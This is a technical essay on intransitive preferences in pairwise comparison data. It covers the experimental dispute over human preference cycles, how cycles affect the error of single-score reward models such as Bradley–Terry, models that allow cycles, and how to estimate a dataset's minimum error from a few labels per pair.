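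Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least one half, then p(A, C) is at least one half. If a set of items violates this condition, no ranking puts the likelier winner first on every pair. Any model that gives each item a single score must then predict the less likely winner on at least one pair, which adds to its error. But a violation doesn't show that anyone has intransitive preferences, since Condorcet's three voters and the adviser both produce a violation without having such preferences.

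Strong stochastic transitivity also requires p(A, C) to be at least as large as both p(A, B) and p(B, C). The Bradley–Terry model always meets this condition. The score difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, so if neither of those is negative, A's advantage over C is at least as large as either.

People can violate the strong condition without any cycle. In an example that Birnbaum recounts, a person is equally likely to choose a trip to Paris or a trip to Rome. With one dollar added to the Rome trip, he always chooses it over Rome alone, but he still chooses it over Paris only half the time. The strong condition would require him to choose it over Paris every time. The ranking "Rome plus a dollar, Rome, Paris" never places an option above one that beats it more than half the time, so a violation like this distorts a single-score model's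 probabilities without forcing it to predict a wrong winner.

Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a different condition, the triangle inequality, because it follows directly from the idea that a person has a consistent ranking at every moment but may change it. Whenever such a person prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The first two preferences must coincide at least p(A, B) + p(B, C) − 1 of the time, so

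p(A, C) ≥ p(A, B) + p(B, C) − 1.

The student's adviser satisfies the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 equals 1/3, the share of offers on which she chose the alumni centre over the coffee shop. A second adviser in the same example chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His choices easily satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality, which requires him to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If he never chooses by mistake, no mixture of consistent rankings can produce his choices.

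### The dispute over Tversky's result

Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices. Each of them judged all ten pairs of five gambles 20 times, with unrelated choices in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. He treated a gamble as preferred if the participant chose it more than half the time, and concluded from the resulting cycles that individuals could be intransitive.

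One objection is statistical. When Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985, only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant. Few people noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. Majority counts are especially unreliable when people are close to indifferent, because 11 choices out of 20 can easily become 9 in the next 20. Tversky's participants also had no way to report indifference.

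The other objection is that even a statistically certain violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't imply an intransitive preference. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data with the triangle inequality, which is a complete test for up to five items. Six of the eight participants violated it, but only one did so significantly. They also applied the test to 107 other sets of results, each combining answers from many people. Twelve sets violated the inequality, four of them significantly, which is fewer than the roughly five false positives expected from 107 tests at the 5% level.

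Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student judged three sets of gambles and saw every pair 20 times. Two sets had cash prizes, and the third had prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One student violated the inequality significantly in both cash sets, and none did so in the third. The researchers conclude that the choices vary but that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

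The test is lenient, however, as their own cycle counts show. They grouped each student's answers into 20 rounds, which gives 200 triples for each set of gambles. Guessing would make about 50 of these cyclic, yet one student with 49 cyclic triples still fitted the model perfectly. Someone who flips a coin for every answer chooses each gamble in a pair half the time, as does someone who draws a new ranking at random before each answer, so the test can't distinguish them. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a person had any ranking in mind.

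Birnbaum makes a similar point in a reply, using two invented participants who each judge three pairs in 100 blocks of trials. The first is consistent within each block, but the ranking changes between blocks: A, B, C in 33 blocks, C, A, B in 33 and B, C, A in 34. The second gives a cycle in every block, 66 times in one direction and 34 times in the other. Both participants choose A over B in about two thirds of blocks, B over C in about two thirds and A over C in about one third. Both therefore pass the triangle inequality, and only the combinations of answers within each block show that the second participant is always intransitive.

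Regenwetter and colleagues simulated how often their test would catch a violation, and the test rejected the model in 76.6% of 1,000 simulated cases. But all 1,000 cases had choice probabilities that broke the inequality, so the figure doesn't apply to someone like Birnbaum's second participant.

The central disagreement is whether a person's successive answers are independent. The mixture model that Regenwetter and colleagues tested assumes they are, with each answer based on a ranking drawn afresh from the person's collection. In that case, a student's answers in two rounds should be equally similar whether the rounds were close together or far apart. Birnbaum found in the same data that similarity declined as the rounds got further apart for 15 of the 18 students, with a median correlation of −0.58. People seem to keep a ranking for a while and then drift to another. If so, the answers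 within a round mostly come from one ranking, and a cycle among them is harder to explain as a mixture of rankings.

Birnbaum's alternative is the true and error model. It assumes that a person's preferences, whether transitive or not, stay fixed during a short block, but that the person sometimes gives a wrong answer. Each pair appears twice in the block, so researchers can estimate the error rate from how often the person's two answers differ.

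The triangle inequality test depends on assuming that people make no slips when they answer. In Birnbaum's example, a person who always ranks A above B and B above C slips on 10% of answers for A against B, 10% for B against C and 30% for A against C. The resulting choice probabilities are 90%, 90% and 70%, the same as those of the second adviser, whose choices Regenwetter and colleagues present as impossible to explain with consistent rankings. The example does require the most slips on the pair furthest apart in the ranking, where most people would expect the fewest.

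Regenwetter and colleagues object in turn to models based on error, because they find it unsatisfying to call nearly half of someone's answers mistakes when participants often choose each of two gambles about half the time. This objection applies most strongly to models that assume a single unchanging preference. The true and error model can attribute some of the variation to changes of preference between blocks, and counts only reversals within a block as errors.

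The two sides agree more about Tversky's result than about how to test it. Birnbaum also considers the evidence for Tversky's kind of cycle very weak, and cites an earlier study of similar gambles that estimated that about 1% of people are truly intransitive. He does single out one of the 18 students, who followed the same four-gamble cycle in 12 of 20 rounds. If answers were independent and every ranking transitive, the chance of that many would be at most 0.8%. But with 18 students and five possible sets of four gambles to search, one such case could be due to chance.

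### Sixty presentations of each choice

Birnbaum's 2021 experiment collected the data that his argument called for. In one of its four sets of gambles, participants drew a marble from an urn with equal numbers of red, white and blue marbles, and the gambles paid as follows:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

X pays more than Y on two colours, Y pays more than Z on two colours, and Z pays more than X on two colours. Anyone who picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

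Each of 24 students completed 30 short sessions over the internet. Every choice appeared twice per session with the gambles in opposite positions, so each student saw it 60 times. Birnbaum left out two students whose answers were close to random. For each of the other 22, he counted how often each combination of three answers appeared in the first and second halves of the repeated choices. He used these counts to estimate slip rates and the share of time the student held each preference pattern.

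Seven of the 22 students had significant intransitive patterns at least part of the time, and 14 showed signs that their true preferences had changed during the study. About 14% of the preference patterns in the whole group were intransitive, but the most common pattern for 20 of the students was a consistent ranking.

The individual records are more informative than the totals. One student followed the cycle about 95% of the time in all four sets, as the rule of counting colours predicts. Another followed it on 110 of 120 occasions in two sets but gave a consistent ranking on 113 of 120 in the other two, which the rule doesn't predict. A third mostly gave consistent rankings at first, then followed the cycle every time in the last eight sessions.

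That third student's choices show how averages can hide a cycle. In one set, the student chose X over Y 45% of the time, Y over Z every time and X over Z 67% of the time. These averages satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, with Y first, X second and Z third, so anyone who had only the averages would have called the student transitive.

The experiment also contradicts the assumption of independent answers. Students reversed 13.5% of their answers within a session and 18.1% between sessions, and for 21 of the 22 students, reversals rose with the time between sessions. If slips alone caused the within-session reversals, they would make only about 7% of triples cyclic. Slips also couldn't explain a student who gives the same cycle for eight sessions in a row.

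These results are good evidence that some people can have stable cycles, but poor evidence of how common cycles are elsewhere. Birnbaum chose the four sets because they had produced the most cycles in an earlier study, and the gambles were designed to provoke them. The 30 sessions took at most two hours altogether, so students saw the same choices every few minutes and may have settled on a rule to get through them. Birnbaum acknowledges that the design could have created some of the preferences he measured. His model also failed to fit three of the 22 students, including the one who switched to a cycle, although that student's answers clearly show the cycle. There is less reason to expect this particular cycle in annotation work, because essays and chatbot responses don't have three columns of prizes to count.

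### Majority cycles among designers

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) measured how often majority judgements of AI-generated images form cycles. They recruited two groups of five professional graphic designers to judge posters, logos and similar work from four image generators. One group judged aesthetic criteria, such as colour harmony, and the other judged how well the images followed a written description. Each of the nine criteria had 80 prompts, and each designer compared the four images for a prompt two at a time. The researchers turned each designer's answers into a ranking, took the majority verdict of the five rankings on every pair, and checked whether any three images formed a cycle.

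They did the same with three existing datasets, repeatedly drawing four items and five people. The datasets contain sushi rankings, film ratings, and rankings of images from other generators. The table also gives the average rank correlation between two people, which is the share of item pairs they order the same way minus the share they order oppositely.

| Data | Prompts or samples with a majority cycle | Average rank correlation |
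|---|---|---|
| Requested text rendered correctly | 6.2% | 0.22 |
| Typographic craft | 7.5% | 0.12 |
| Visual hierarchy | 8.7% | 0.13 |
| Colour accuracy | 11.3% | 0.14 |
| Mood and tone | 12.5% | 0.15 |
| Colour harmony | 13.8% | 0.10 |
| Overall preference, aesthetic group | 15.0% | 0.16 |
| Overall preference, description group | 15.0% | 0.16 |
| Spatial accuracy | 15.0% | 0.18 |
| Images from other generators | 6.0% | 0.30 |
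| Sushi | 10.7% | 0.14 |
| Films | 14.6% | 0.22 |
| Five random rankings | 21.1% | 0.00 |

On every criterion, majority cycles were less common than random rankings would produce. The difference is statistically significant for only four of the nine criteria, but each test is weak because it uses only 80 prompts. Across all nine, 84 of the 720 prompts had a cycle, compared with about 152 expected from random rankings, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between criteria are less certain, since a rate of 15% from 80 prompts has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

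More agreement doesn't always mean fewer cycles. People agreed more about films than about sushi, but films had the higher cycle rate. This may be partly because the film data are ratings from 1 to 5, so one person often gives several films the same rating. Turning tied ratings into a strict ranking adds an arbitrary order, which can create cycles that nobody's preferences contain. The low rate for the other image dataset also calls for some caution, because Zhu and colleagues used only the best four of its nine generators.

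Zhu and colleagues also argue that the low cycle rates rule out groups of designers with opposed tastes, because such groups would push the rate above 21.1%. In their view, the designers share a weak common ranking with random variation around it, so a model of the average designer should work better than one that allows for several kinds of taste.

If a panel with an odd number of members splits into two groups, and the members of each group agree on a ranking, the majority verdicts cannot form a cycle, whatever the two rankings are, because the larger group decides every pair. Suppose three of five designers rank the images A, B, C, D and the other two rank them D, C, B, A. The three outvote the two on every pair, so the majority ranking is A, B, C, D.

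Even a wide range of tastes may produce no cycles. Suppose designs vary from plain to ornate, and each designer prefers whichever design is closer to a personal ideal. The majority always sides with the designer whose ideal is the middle one of the five, so its verdicts match that designer's ranking. Opposed groups produce cycles only in particular arrangements, such as Condorcet's, where there are at least three groups and none has a majority. Mistakes within the groups would add some cycles, but there is no general reason to expect more cycles than random rankings would produce.

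The rank correlations provide better evidence against the most extreme split. If three designers always had the reverse ranking of the other two, the average correlation would be −0.2, and all nine averages are positive. But if four designers shared a ranking and the fifth reversed it, the average would be +0.2, close to several of those observed, and there would be no cycles. Camps that agree on some pairs and clash on others could also produce positive averages. In both groups, Zhu and colleagues found one designer who disagreed with the others more than anyone else did on most criteria. They suggest giving such designers less weight or collecting their judgements again. A repeat test would show whether their tastes are steady.

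The majority cycles also can't show whether any individual designer's judgements were intransitive, because the researchers first converted each designer's six answers into a strict ranking. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the answers and sorted the images by score. If a designer preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and liked D least, the first three images would have two wins each and equal scores. Any strict ranking of the three would contradict at least one answer and hide the cycle.

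Zhu and colleagues report that the released data contain no intransitive triples. That would be remarkable if it refers to the designers' original answers. Counting each designer separately, there were 3,600 sets of four images, which contain 14,400 triples. A slip rate of just 1% on every pair would produce about 140 intransitive triples. The comparison tool may have filled in answers that followed from earlier ones, which would fit the description of designers choosing until "their ranking was settled". Alternatively, the statement may refer to the answers after they were converted to rankings.

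The same limitation affects the InstructGPT and translation comparisons, which also come from rankings. Pairs taken from a single ranking cannot form a cycle, even if the annotator's answers would have formed one had each pair appeared alone. To find cycles within individuals, researchers need the same person's separate answers to all three pairs of a triple. They also need at least two answers to each pair to distinguish a stable cycle from a slip.

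## What cycles cost a model that gives each item one score

A model that gives each item one score ranks the items, and no ranking can reproduce a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then each item has won once. But any ranking implies that the last item loses to both of the others, which contradicts that item's win. The ranking A, B, C is wrong only about C beating A, while the reverse ranking C, B, A is wrong about the other two answers. The model therefore gets at least one answer wrong in every cyclic triple.

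If the cyclic triples in a dataset come from slips, adding a third of the answers in those triples to the error floor counts the same mistakes twice.

### Cycles that the error floor already includes

The annotator from the previous section, who ranks A, B, C and slips on 10% of answers, produces a cycle in 9% of triples. A ranking misses at least one of the three answers in each cycle, so an analyst might add 3 points to the 10% error floor and conclude that no single-score model can get below 13% error.

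A model that ranks the items A, B, C is wrong on exactly 10% of her answers. About a third of those mistakes fall in cyclic triples and the rest in triples that look consistent, but all are slips that the floor already includes. An unrestricted predictor would choose the same three winners and make the same mistakes. If an annotator guesses, a quarter of her triples are cyclic, but the cycles add no error because every predictor is already wrong half the time.

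A ranking adds error only when the choice probabilities themselves form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. This holds whether the cycle comes from one person's stable habit or from pooling people who are each consistent but rank the items differently.

### A cycle with two-to-one odds

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, and the test set contains the three pairs equally often. An unrestricted predictor picks the likelier winner every time and is wrong on 1/3 of answers. The ranking A, B, C is wrong on 1/3 of answers for the first two pairs and 2/3 for the third, or 4/9 on average. No ranking does better, so the cycle raises a single-score model's error rate by at least 1/9, or 11.1 percentage points.

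The Bradley–Terry model is wrong half the time here, which is worse than the 4/9 error of a good order. When every pair has the same number of answers, its maximum-likelihood fit orders the items by their total wins. Each item wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three get the same score. In a real sample, the win totals would differ slightly by chance, but the resulting order would be about as likely to be bad, with an error of 5/9, as good. With equal scores, the model's log loss is 0.693, compared with a lowest possible value of 0.637.

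Dong and colleagues use the same probabilities to show why no scores can fit them. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. The three differences, A minus B, B minus C and C minus A, always add up to zero. But to fit odds of two to one, each difference would have to be 0.693, and the three would add up to 2.08.

The cost grows as the cycle becomes firmer. The table assumes that all three pairs are equally common and equally lopsided.

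| Probability of each win in the cycle | Error floor | Best ranking's error | Extra error | Log-loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45.0% | 48.3% | 3.3 points | 0.688 |
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 11.1 points | 0.637 |
| 80% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 points | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 33.3 points | 0.000 |

In every row, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all items the same score, with an error of 50% and a log loss of 0.693. In the last row, everyone always gives the same three answers, so an unrestricted predictor is never wrong, while the best ranking gets a third of the answers wrong.

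A Bradley–Terry model can also pick a wrong winner when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. The ranking A, B, C puts the likelier winner first in every pair, and its error of 30% is the lowest possible. But B wins 65% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, so the fit puts B first and its error is 36.7%. The extra 6.7 points come from how the model chooses its scores, and a different fitting method could avoid them. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, consider the strong assumptions of the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models limiting and study a more flexible model. Relaxing the shape of the curve that converts score differences into probabilities can improve the fitted probabilities, but it can't remove the error caused by a true cycle as long as the probabilities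 have to follow a ranking.

The two-to-one example also shows how Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's excess log loss. The excess is 0.057 whether the model's internal representation fails to distinguish A from C or distinguishes all three responses. Under their division, all of it comes from lost information in the first case and from the cycle in the second.

In their experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total excess loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. Cycles alone can't explain this, because any score computed from a coarser representation can also be computed from a richer one that keeps all of its distinctions. Extra detail therefore can't raise the total if the true probabilities are known and the best scores are found. The total probably rose at larger sizes because of how the researchers obtained the scores.

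### The cost for any number of items

Each pair that a ranking reverses adds |2p − 1|, the size of its margin, to the error on that pair. For a whole test set,

extra error = sum of w × |2p − 1| over the pairs that the ranking reverses,

where w is the share of held-out comparisons that involve the pair. In the two-to-one cycle, the ranking reverses one pair with a weight of 1/3 and a margin of 1/3, which gives 1/9.

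The best ranking depends on how often each pair appears as well as on the margins. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. If the pairs are equally common, ranking A above C despite the majority loses the least accuracy, 0.1/3 or 3.3 points. But if that pair makes up 80% of the test set and the others 10% each, ranking A above C lowers accuracy by 8 points. Ranking C above B lowers it by only 6, so the best ranking changes from A, B, C to C, A, B.

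The number of cycles is a poor guide to how badly a model that gives each item one score fits the data. In the previous section's example of 102 items, a single reversal between the first and last items created 100 cyclic triples, but a ranking can fit all of the 5,151 pairs except that one.

To find the lowest possible cost, draw an arrow from the likelier winner of each pair to the likelier loser and give it a weight of w × |2p − 1|. The task is then to find the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal leaves no cycles, which is called the minimum feedback arc set problem. *An Efficient Semi-Streaming PTAS for Tournament Feedback ArcSet with Few Passes* (2021) explains that this is equivalent to finding the ranking that disagrees with the fewest comparisons, a task that also arises in machine translation and in ranking search results.

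The problem is hard because cycles overlap. Suppose two cycles share a pair that carries a penalty of 3 points if reversed, and each cycle also has an unshared pair with a penalty of 2. Reversing the pair with the smallest penalty in each cycle gives a total of 4 points, but reversing the shared pair breaks both cycles for a total of 3. With many items, each reversal can break some cycles and create others, so there is no safe way to settle the pairs one at a time. Checking every ranking is practical for four items, which have 24 rankings, but not for 20 items, which have about 2.4 billion billion.

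Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, describe the problem as NP-hard even when every pair has an arrow, so a fast method that always found the exact answer would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Some fast methods come within any chosen percentage of the minimum, but *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) notes that the running time of one of them grows doubly exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks.

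The number of cycles that have no pair in common is a lower bound on the number of reversals needed, because each needs at least one reversal of its own. Song and colleagues study a class of cases in which a weighted version of this bound always equals the minimum, and they give fast exact algorithms for those cases.

The problem is much easier if the cycles come only from mistakes about a true order. *Sorting from Noisy Information* points out that an ordinary sorting algorithm then recovers the order with high probability if it repeats each comparison several times. The number of repeats needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of items. This works only if the repeated answers are independent. If the choice probabilities themselves form a cycle, repeating the comparisons only strengthens the evidence for that cycle.

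### The likely size of the cost in human data

The study of graphic designers in the previous section allows a rough estimate. Five designers compared four images for each prompt, and their majority verdicts formed a cycle on 84 of 720 prompts. The estimate treats the five as the whole pool, so a three-to-two majority means a choice probability of 60%. A designer with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so five such designers give at most ten agreeing answers. Three verdicts with at least four supporters each would require at least twelve, so at least one pair in every cycle must have split three to two.

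Reversing that pair adds 20 points to the error on one of the prompt's six pairs, or 3.3 points averaged over the prompt. Some arrangements of two overlapping cycles can double that increase. Across all 720 prompts, the cycles therefore add between 0.4 and 0.8 points to the error of the best single-score model. On the same assumption, ordinary disagreement among the designers sets a minimum error of between about 20% and 30%.

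Cycles would probably cause even less error in a larger pool of designers, since five people can produce a majority cycle by chance. The estimate leaves out cycles within one designer's own judgements, which these data can't show.

Cycles can cause much more error in a model of a single person. Birnbaum ran an experiment with gambles chosen to provoke cycles, and one student followed the same cycle about 95% of the time. Any ranking fitted to that student's answers would be wrong on at least 32% of them, while a predictor that chose the winner of each pair separately would be wrong on no more than about 5%.

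### Models that allow cycles

A table with a separate probability for every pair can represent any cycle, but data on one pair can't improve its estimates for other pairs. The models below are compromises between such a table and one score per item.

The best known is the blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims published in 2016. Each item has two positions in a space with d dimensions, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. An item has an advantage if its blade is close to its opponent's chest and its own chest is far from the opponent's blade. In the notation of *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), the log-odds that a beats b are

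|b_blade − a_chest|² − |a_blade − b_chest|² + γ_a − γ_b,

where γ is an ordinary score. Without the first two terms, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) explains the idea through rock-paper-scissors. Rock's blade is placed at Scissors' chest, Scissors' blade at Paper's chest, and Paper's blade at Rock's chest. If the three chests form an equilateral triangle with sides of length L and the ordinary scores are equal, each winner has log-odds of L². A side of about 0.83 gives the two-to-one cycle, and longer sides make each winner more likely to win.

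This flexibility makes the model hard to fit. According to *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, the blade-chest model performs well when it has many dimensions, roughly in proportion to the number of items. The number of parameters then grows with the square of the number of items, as it does for a table with one entry per pair. Fitting can also have several local optima, so a search may stop at a poor solution.

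Another approach scores each item separately on several attributes, and the item that scores higher on most of them wins. With one attribute this produces a ranking, but with three it can produce cycles, much like the rule of counting colours in Birnbaum's gambles.

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, avoid choosing a number of dimensions. They put the log-odds for all pairs in one table and look for the values that make the observed results most probable, while limiting the table's nuclear norm. This norm is a measure of complexity that stays small when a few simple patterns account for most of the table. The Bradley–Terry model allows only one such pattern. Because the problem is convex, any solution that a search settles on is the best one. Lee and Chen also prove that, up to a constant factor, no other method can guarantee a smaller error in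 the estimated probabilities.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, instead use a mixture of rankings. They assume that each answer comes from one of several Bradley–Terry models, chosen at random with fixed probabilities, and that each model has some chance of answering with a coin flip. The average of these models may not follow a ranking, even though each model does. For example, Condorcet's three rankings produce the two-to-one cycle exactly if they are equally common and the answers within each ranking involve no randomness.

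A mixture of rankings can't give each winner in an even three-item cycle a probability above 2/3, because every ranking contradicts at least one of the three answers. If everyone always chose in that cycle, the best mixture would predict every held-out winner correctly, but its log loss would be 0.405 instead of zero. A blade-chest model could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

### Held-out results

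Most published tests of these models don't use human judgements. Lee and Chen trained theirs on the results of professional matches in men's tennis and the video game StarCraft II, and held out 30% of the matches for testing.

| Data | Players | Pairs of players who had met | Bradley–Terry error | Lee and Chen's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 1,958 | 1.9% | 28.7% | 23.4% |
| Tennis | 723 | 6.4% | 34.2% | 34.8% |

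The flexible model did clearly better on StarCraft II and slightly worse on tennis. Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft players can choose from many units and strategies with different strengths, while professional tennis players have to be good at everything. If tennis has few cycles, the extra parameters only make the estimates less precise.

The gain on StarCraft II can't be attributed to cycles alone. Lee and Chen held out individual matches, so the same two players could meet in both the training and test data, and a flexible model can learn how that pairing tends to go. Their estimate that 70% of triples violate stochastic transitivity also covers more than cycles. They count a triple if one player does at least as well against the stronger of two opponents as against the weaker one, which can happen even when a ranking correctly predicts the likelier winner of every match-up.

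The evidence for human choices is weaker. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) reports that its model predicted more accurately than several competing methods on data that include games, elections and other social choices. But a more flexible model can predict better for reasons other than cycles, such as estimating more accurately how lopsided each pair is. Dong and colleagues applied their analysis to human preferences, but calculated the losses on the full datasets instead of on held-out answers.

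Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable accident. They used dilemmas with one person on each side and 50 types of person, defined by traits such as age, profession and whether the person was crossing legally. The largest of the three fitted components, with 59% of the weight, represents a tendency to spare children and pregnant women and to sacrifice executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, represents a preference for sparing law-abiding and high-status people at the expense of children and pregnant women. The researchers do not interpret the third, which has 15%.

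This result describes the human data but doesn't show that a mixture predicts people's answers better. Chawla and colleagues ran their held-out and intransitivity tests only on language models. The mixture also uses only counts of how often each type of person was chosen over each other type, with no record of who answered. Its components could therefore correspond to groups of respondents, to different moods or readings of the same dilemma, or only to a poor fit between human choices and the Bradley–Terry curve.

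The researchers also asked seven open-weight language models to compare jokes, Moral Machine characters, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, varying the wording and order of the options. Even with the wording and order held fixed, the language models violated strong stochastic transitivity more often than the researchers' model of a single noisy ranking predicted. Some of these violations were true cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

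Chawla and colleagues tested prediction by holding out every answer on a fifth of the pairs at a time and measuring the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The mixture matched or beat both single-ranking models in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. A lower squared error doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong winners, so these gains can't be converted into a rate of wrong winners on held-out pairs.

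For five of the seven language models, the mixture found more than one component in the joke comparisons but predicted held-out jokes little better than a single ranking did. Finding three components in the human data is therefore weak evidence that a mixture would reduce held-out error there. Different components also needn't represent different values. In the city comparisons, two of the components for DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population and the dominant one ranked it 41st. Denver is actually 19th, and the researchers describe this as confusion about particular cities.

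### Datasets in which the cost is absent or hidden

A cycle needs at least three items that people compare with one another. Many datasets for training reward models have only two responses per prompt, and annotators never compare responses to different prompts. A single-score model can then match any choice probability by setting the difference between the two scores to the log-odds. Cycles therefore add no error on such a test set, even if people's preferences would have formed a cycle with a third response.

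In larger sets, some ranking will also always agree with the likelier winner of each pair if the comparisons never form a closed loop. Comparing A with B, B with C and C with D forms no loop, but also comparing A with D, for example, would close one. A cycle needs at least three pairs for the same prompt, and MultiPref has only about two per prompt on average.

A low error on such data doesn't show that a single score is enough for every later use. Developers often use a reward model to choose the best of many responses to a prompt, including ones that annotators never compared. If people's preferences among those responses form a cycle, most people would prefer some other response to whichever one the model selects. A test on isolated pairs doesn't reveal the cycle.

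When people rank three or more responses per prompt, cycles can increase a single-score model's error without appearing in the data. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of people with each of Condorcet's three rankings, and researchers ask one randomly chosen person to rank the responses to each prompt. Each ranking is transitive, so the dataset contains no cyclic triples. A single-score model will still be wrong on at least 4/9 of the comparisons on average, compared with 1/3 for an unrestricted predictor. With only one ranking per prompt, counting cycles cannot distinguish the extra 11 percentage points of error from ordinary disagreement.

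## Estimating the minimum error of a dataset from few labels

Researchers have to estimate a pair's choice probability from a few answers. Two answers per pair are enough to place the dataset's minimum error within a range, and four or more can narrow that range. The most obvious estimate, the average share of annotators in the minority, is too low, which makes the best possible accuracy look higher than it is.

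### Starting from two answers per pair

Among the pairs that two different annotators judged, leaving out ties, the share with matching answers is an unbiased estimate of the agreement rate a. The bounds derived earlier put the minimum error between (1 − √(2a − 1))/2 and 1 − a. If the answers match on 730 of 1,000 pairs, the range is 16.1% to 27%. The 73% agreement rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and allowing for two standard errors in each direction widens the range to about 14% to 30%. If many pairs share a prompt or an annotator, the standard error is larger, and resampling whole prompts or annotators gives a better estimate of it.

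If a pair has more than two answers, each answer can be compared with every other. Five answers make ten comparisons. A four-to-one vote gives six matches out of ten, and a three-to-two vote gives four.

A third answer per pair reduces the sampling error but doesn't narrow the range of possible minimum errors, because three annotators are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), and the agreement rate already determines the average of p(1 − p). With four or more answers, the share of unanimous pairs also depends on the fourth power of the margin, which helps distinguish a dataset of moderately contested pairs from one that mixes unanimous and evenly split pairs.

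### Why the average minority share is too low

When each pair has several answers, averaging the minority vote share over all pairs gives an estimate of the minimum error. A four-to-one vote, for example, has a minority share of 20%. Ishida and colleagues study this estimator for binary classification. It is unbiased if the shares are the true probabilities, but biased if they come from a limited number of annotators.

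If every annotator labels a pair by flipping a coin, the true minimum error on that pair is 50%. Three annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time, for a minority share of zero, and will otherwise split two to one, for a minority share of one third. The minority share therefore averages 25% with three annotators, and 31% with five.

The vote share is right on average. *Judging with Confidence* shows that its variance is p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true share and m is the number of annotators, so with five annotators and p = 0.7 it is typically off by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The minimum error estimate is biased because it always takes the smaller share. If a pair's true split is 70 to 30 and three of five annotators choose the less popular item, the estimator records a minority of 40%, even though the less popular item received 60% of the votes.

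| Answers per pair | True split 50 to 50 | True split 70 to 30 | True split 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 25.0% | 21.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 25.4% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 37.7% | 28.8% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 44.4% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| True floor | 50.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

With two or three answers per comparison, the average minority share is half the disagreement rate. At 73% agreement it is 13.5%, which is below the lower bound of 16.1%. The range calculated from the agreement rate is therefore more informative, and it uses the same data.

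Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the average minority share never overestimates the minimum error in expectation. They also show that, with m labels per pair, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m on pairs with a clear favourite, but only to 1/√m on evenly split pairs.

For 10,000 small photographs sorted into animals and other things, with about 50 labels each, the guarantee limits the bias to 0.28 percentage points, while the earlier bound of Ishida and colleagues allowed 55.7. The 0.28 figure relies on the best classifier being wrong on only 0.05% of the photographs. For preference data whose minimum error could be as high as 25%, the same formula guarantees only that the bias is below about 14 points with 50 labels per pair.

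### Splitting the annotators

Ishida and colleagues remove the bias by also telling the estimator which answer is more likely. The estimator then counts votes for the other answer as errors, even when they are in the majority. This measures the error of a predictor that always picks the more likely answer, so the estimate is unbiased even with a single vote per pair.

In preference data, we don't know which answer most annotators would choose for each pair, but we can guess it from some annotators' labels and test the guess on others'. The guess is the majority answer of one group, with ties broken at random, and the estimated error is how often the other group's answers contradict it. This estimate is too high on average, because no predictor can beat the minimum error on average. The share of labels that disagree with the majority on their own pair is too low on average. If annotators split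 70 to 30 on every pair, the minimum error is 30%. With five annotators per pair, predicting each annotator from the other four gives an average error of 38.6%, while the average minority share is 25.4%.

Inoshita uses a split of this kind to avoid circularity. He estimates the minimum error from half of each item's annotators and tests the classifier against the answers of the other half. If he used the same annotators for both, majorities that arose by chance would make the limit look generous and also affect whether the classifier appeared to reach it.

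Another check is to split the annotators randomly in half and see whether the two majorities agree. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) applied this to pairs of clips from commercial text-to-speech systems, each judged by 15 listeners. On pairs with a clear majority, 76.4% of individual listeners agreed with it, which the paper treats as an upper bound on what a predictor can reach. But the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. On an older dataset of speech with more obvious flaws, they agreed 81% of the time.

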